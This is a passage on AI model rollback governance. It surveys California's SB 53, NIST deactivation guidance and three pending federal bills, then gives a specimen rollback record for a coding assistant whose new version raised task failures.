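California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they respond to critical safety incidents. Developers must report these incidents to the state within 15 days and can face financial penalties for breaking the commitments in their frameworks, according to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill. The law defines the incidents narrowly, covering events such as deaths, stolen model weights and loss of control, so a drop in answer quality would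 not normally count.

Penalties for broken promises make those promises more credible, but also give companies a reason to promise less. A developer that publishes "we will withdraw a model within two hours of a confirmed severe alarm" takes a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. A law that required every framework to state a time limit, but let the developer choose its length, would reduce that disadvantage.

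The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that organisations have mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and make sure people understand who is responsible for using those mechanisms. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) adds that organisations should set specific criteria for deactivation, review them regularly and plan how to tell the people affected. A written rollback threshold with a named owner would satisfy most of this, whether the rollback is automatic or triggered by a person.

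Congress could add stronger duties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals pending in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference | Possible effect on rollback |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Leaves most choices about triggers to companies |
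| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Could complicate a quick repair if changed versions need approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Makes a slow or missed rollback more expensive |

The effects in the last column are inferences, and the details could change before any vote. Transformer's comparison mentions no rule on whether a person or a machine should start a rollback. Liability would probably influence that choice more than approval before release would, because a court could ask why a company waited for a person to respond when its alarm was working, or why it let an untested alarm interrupt a service customers relied on.

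### A specimen rollback record

A good record lets someone who was not there reconstruct the decision. The system should log times and measurements automatically, because people remember them badly after a stressful incident. If an AI agent recommended or ordered the rollback, the record should also include the agent's version, the evidence it received and the limits on what it could do. Operators should keep the same record for decisions to do nothing, vetoes and unanswered alarms.

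Someone other than the threshold's owner should make the later verdict, because the owner has an interest in finding that the alarm was right. After a year, the operator can use these verdicts to measure the alarm's precision and the cost of needless rollbacks. Operators otherwise have to guess these two figures when they apply the cost rule.

The specimen below describes an illustrative regression in a programming assistant. The operator had given the new version to a fifth of its users.

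| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Version 41 added a system prompt line asking for shorter answers; weights and serving code unchanged |
| Version restored | Version 40, marked fit for return on 10 May after a rollback test |
| Signal | Failed coding tasks on the same traffic: 14% of 1,200 answers from version 41, 9% of 1,200 from version 40 |
| Threshold | Failure rate at least 3 percentage points higher, with an e-value above 100; the measured e-value was 140 |
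| Threshold's owner | Head of coding quality, who last reviewed it on 2 March |
| Approval of the trigger | Director of engineering, 9 March, for one year; the machine reverses unless a person vetoes within 30 minutes |
| Change released | 14 May, 12:00 |
| Alarm and page | 15 May, 03:00 |
| Page acknowledged | 03:04, first engineer on call |
| Who could veto | First engineer on call; second engineer if the first did not answer; neither needed a manager's permission |
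| Human decision | None recorded by 03:30; the first engineer was still reading the summary |
| Rollback started | 03:30, by default |
| Rollback completed | 03:50 |
| Lags | Detection 15 hours, decision 30 minutes, execution 20 minutes |
| Sessions in progress | Finished on version 41, with a notice to users |
| Users told | Status page at 04:00; email to affected customers at 09:00 with the dates, the fault and advice to recheck code written in that period |
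| Legal check | Company lawyer, 10:00: no reportable incident |
| Evidence kept | Version 41 in full, its logs and all 2,400 scored answers, for five years |
| Reinstatement | Locked until a named person approves it |
| Later verdict | 22 May, by a reviewer from another team: true alarm. Removing the prompt line returned failures to 9%. The engineer acted reasonably, but the summary took too long to read, and its designer will shorten it by 5 June |
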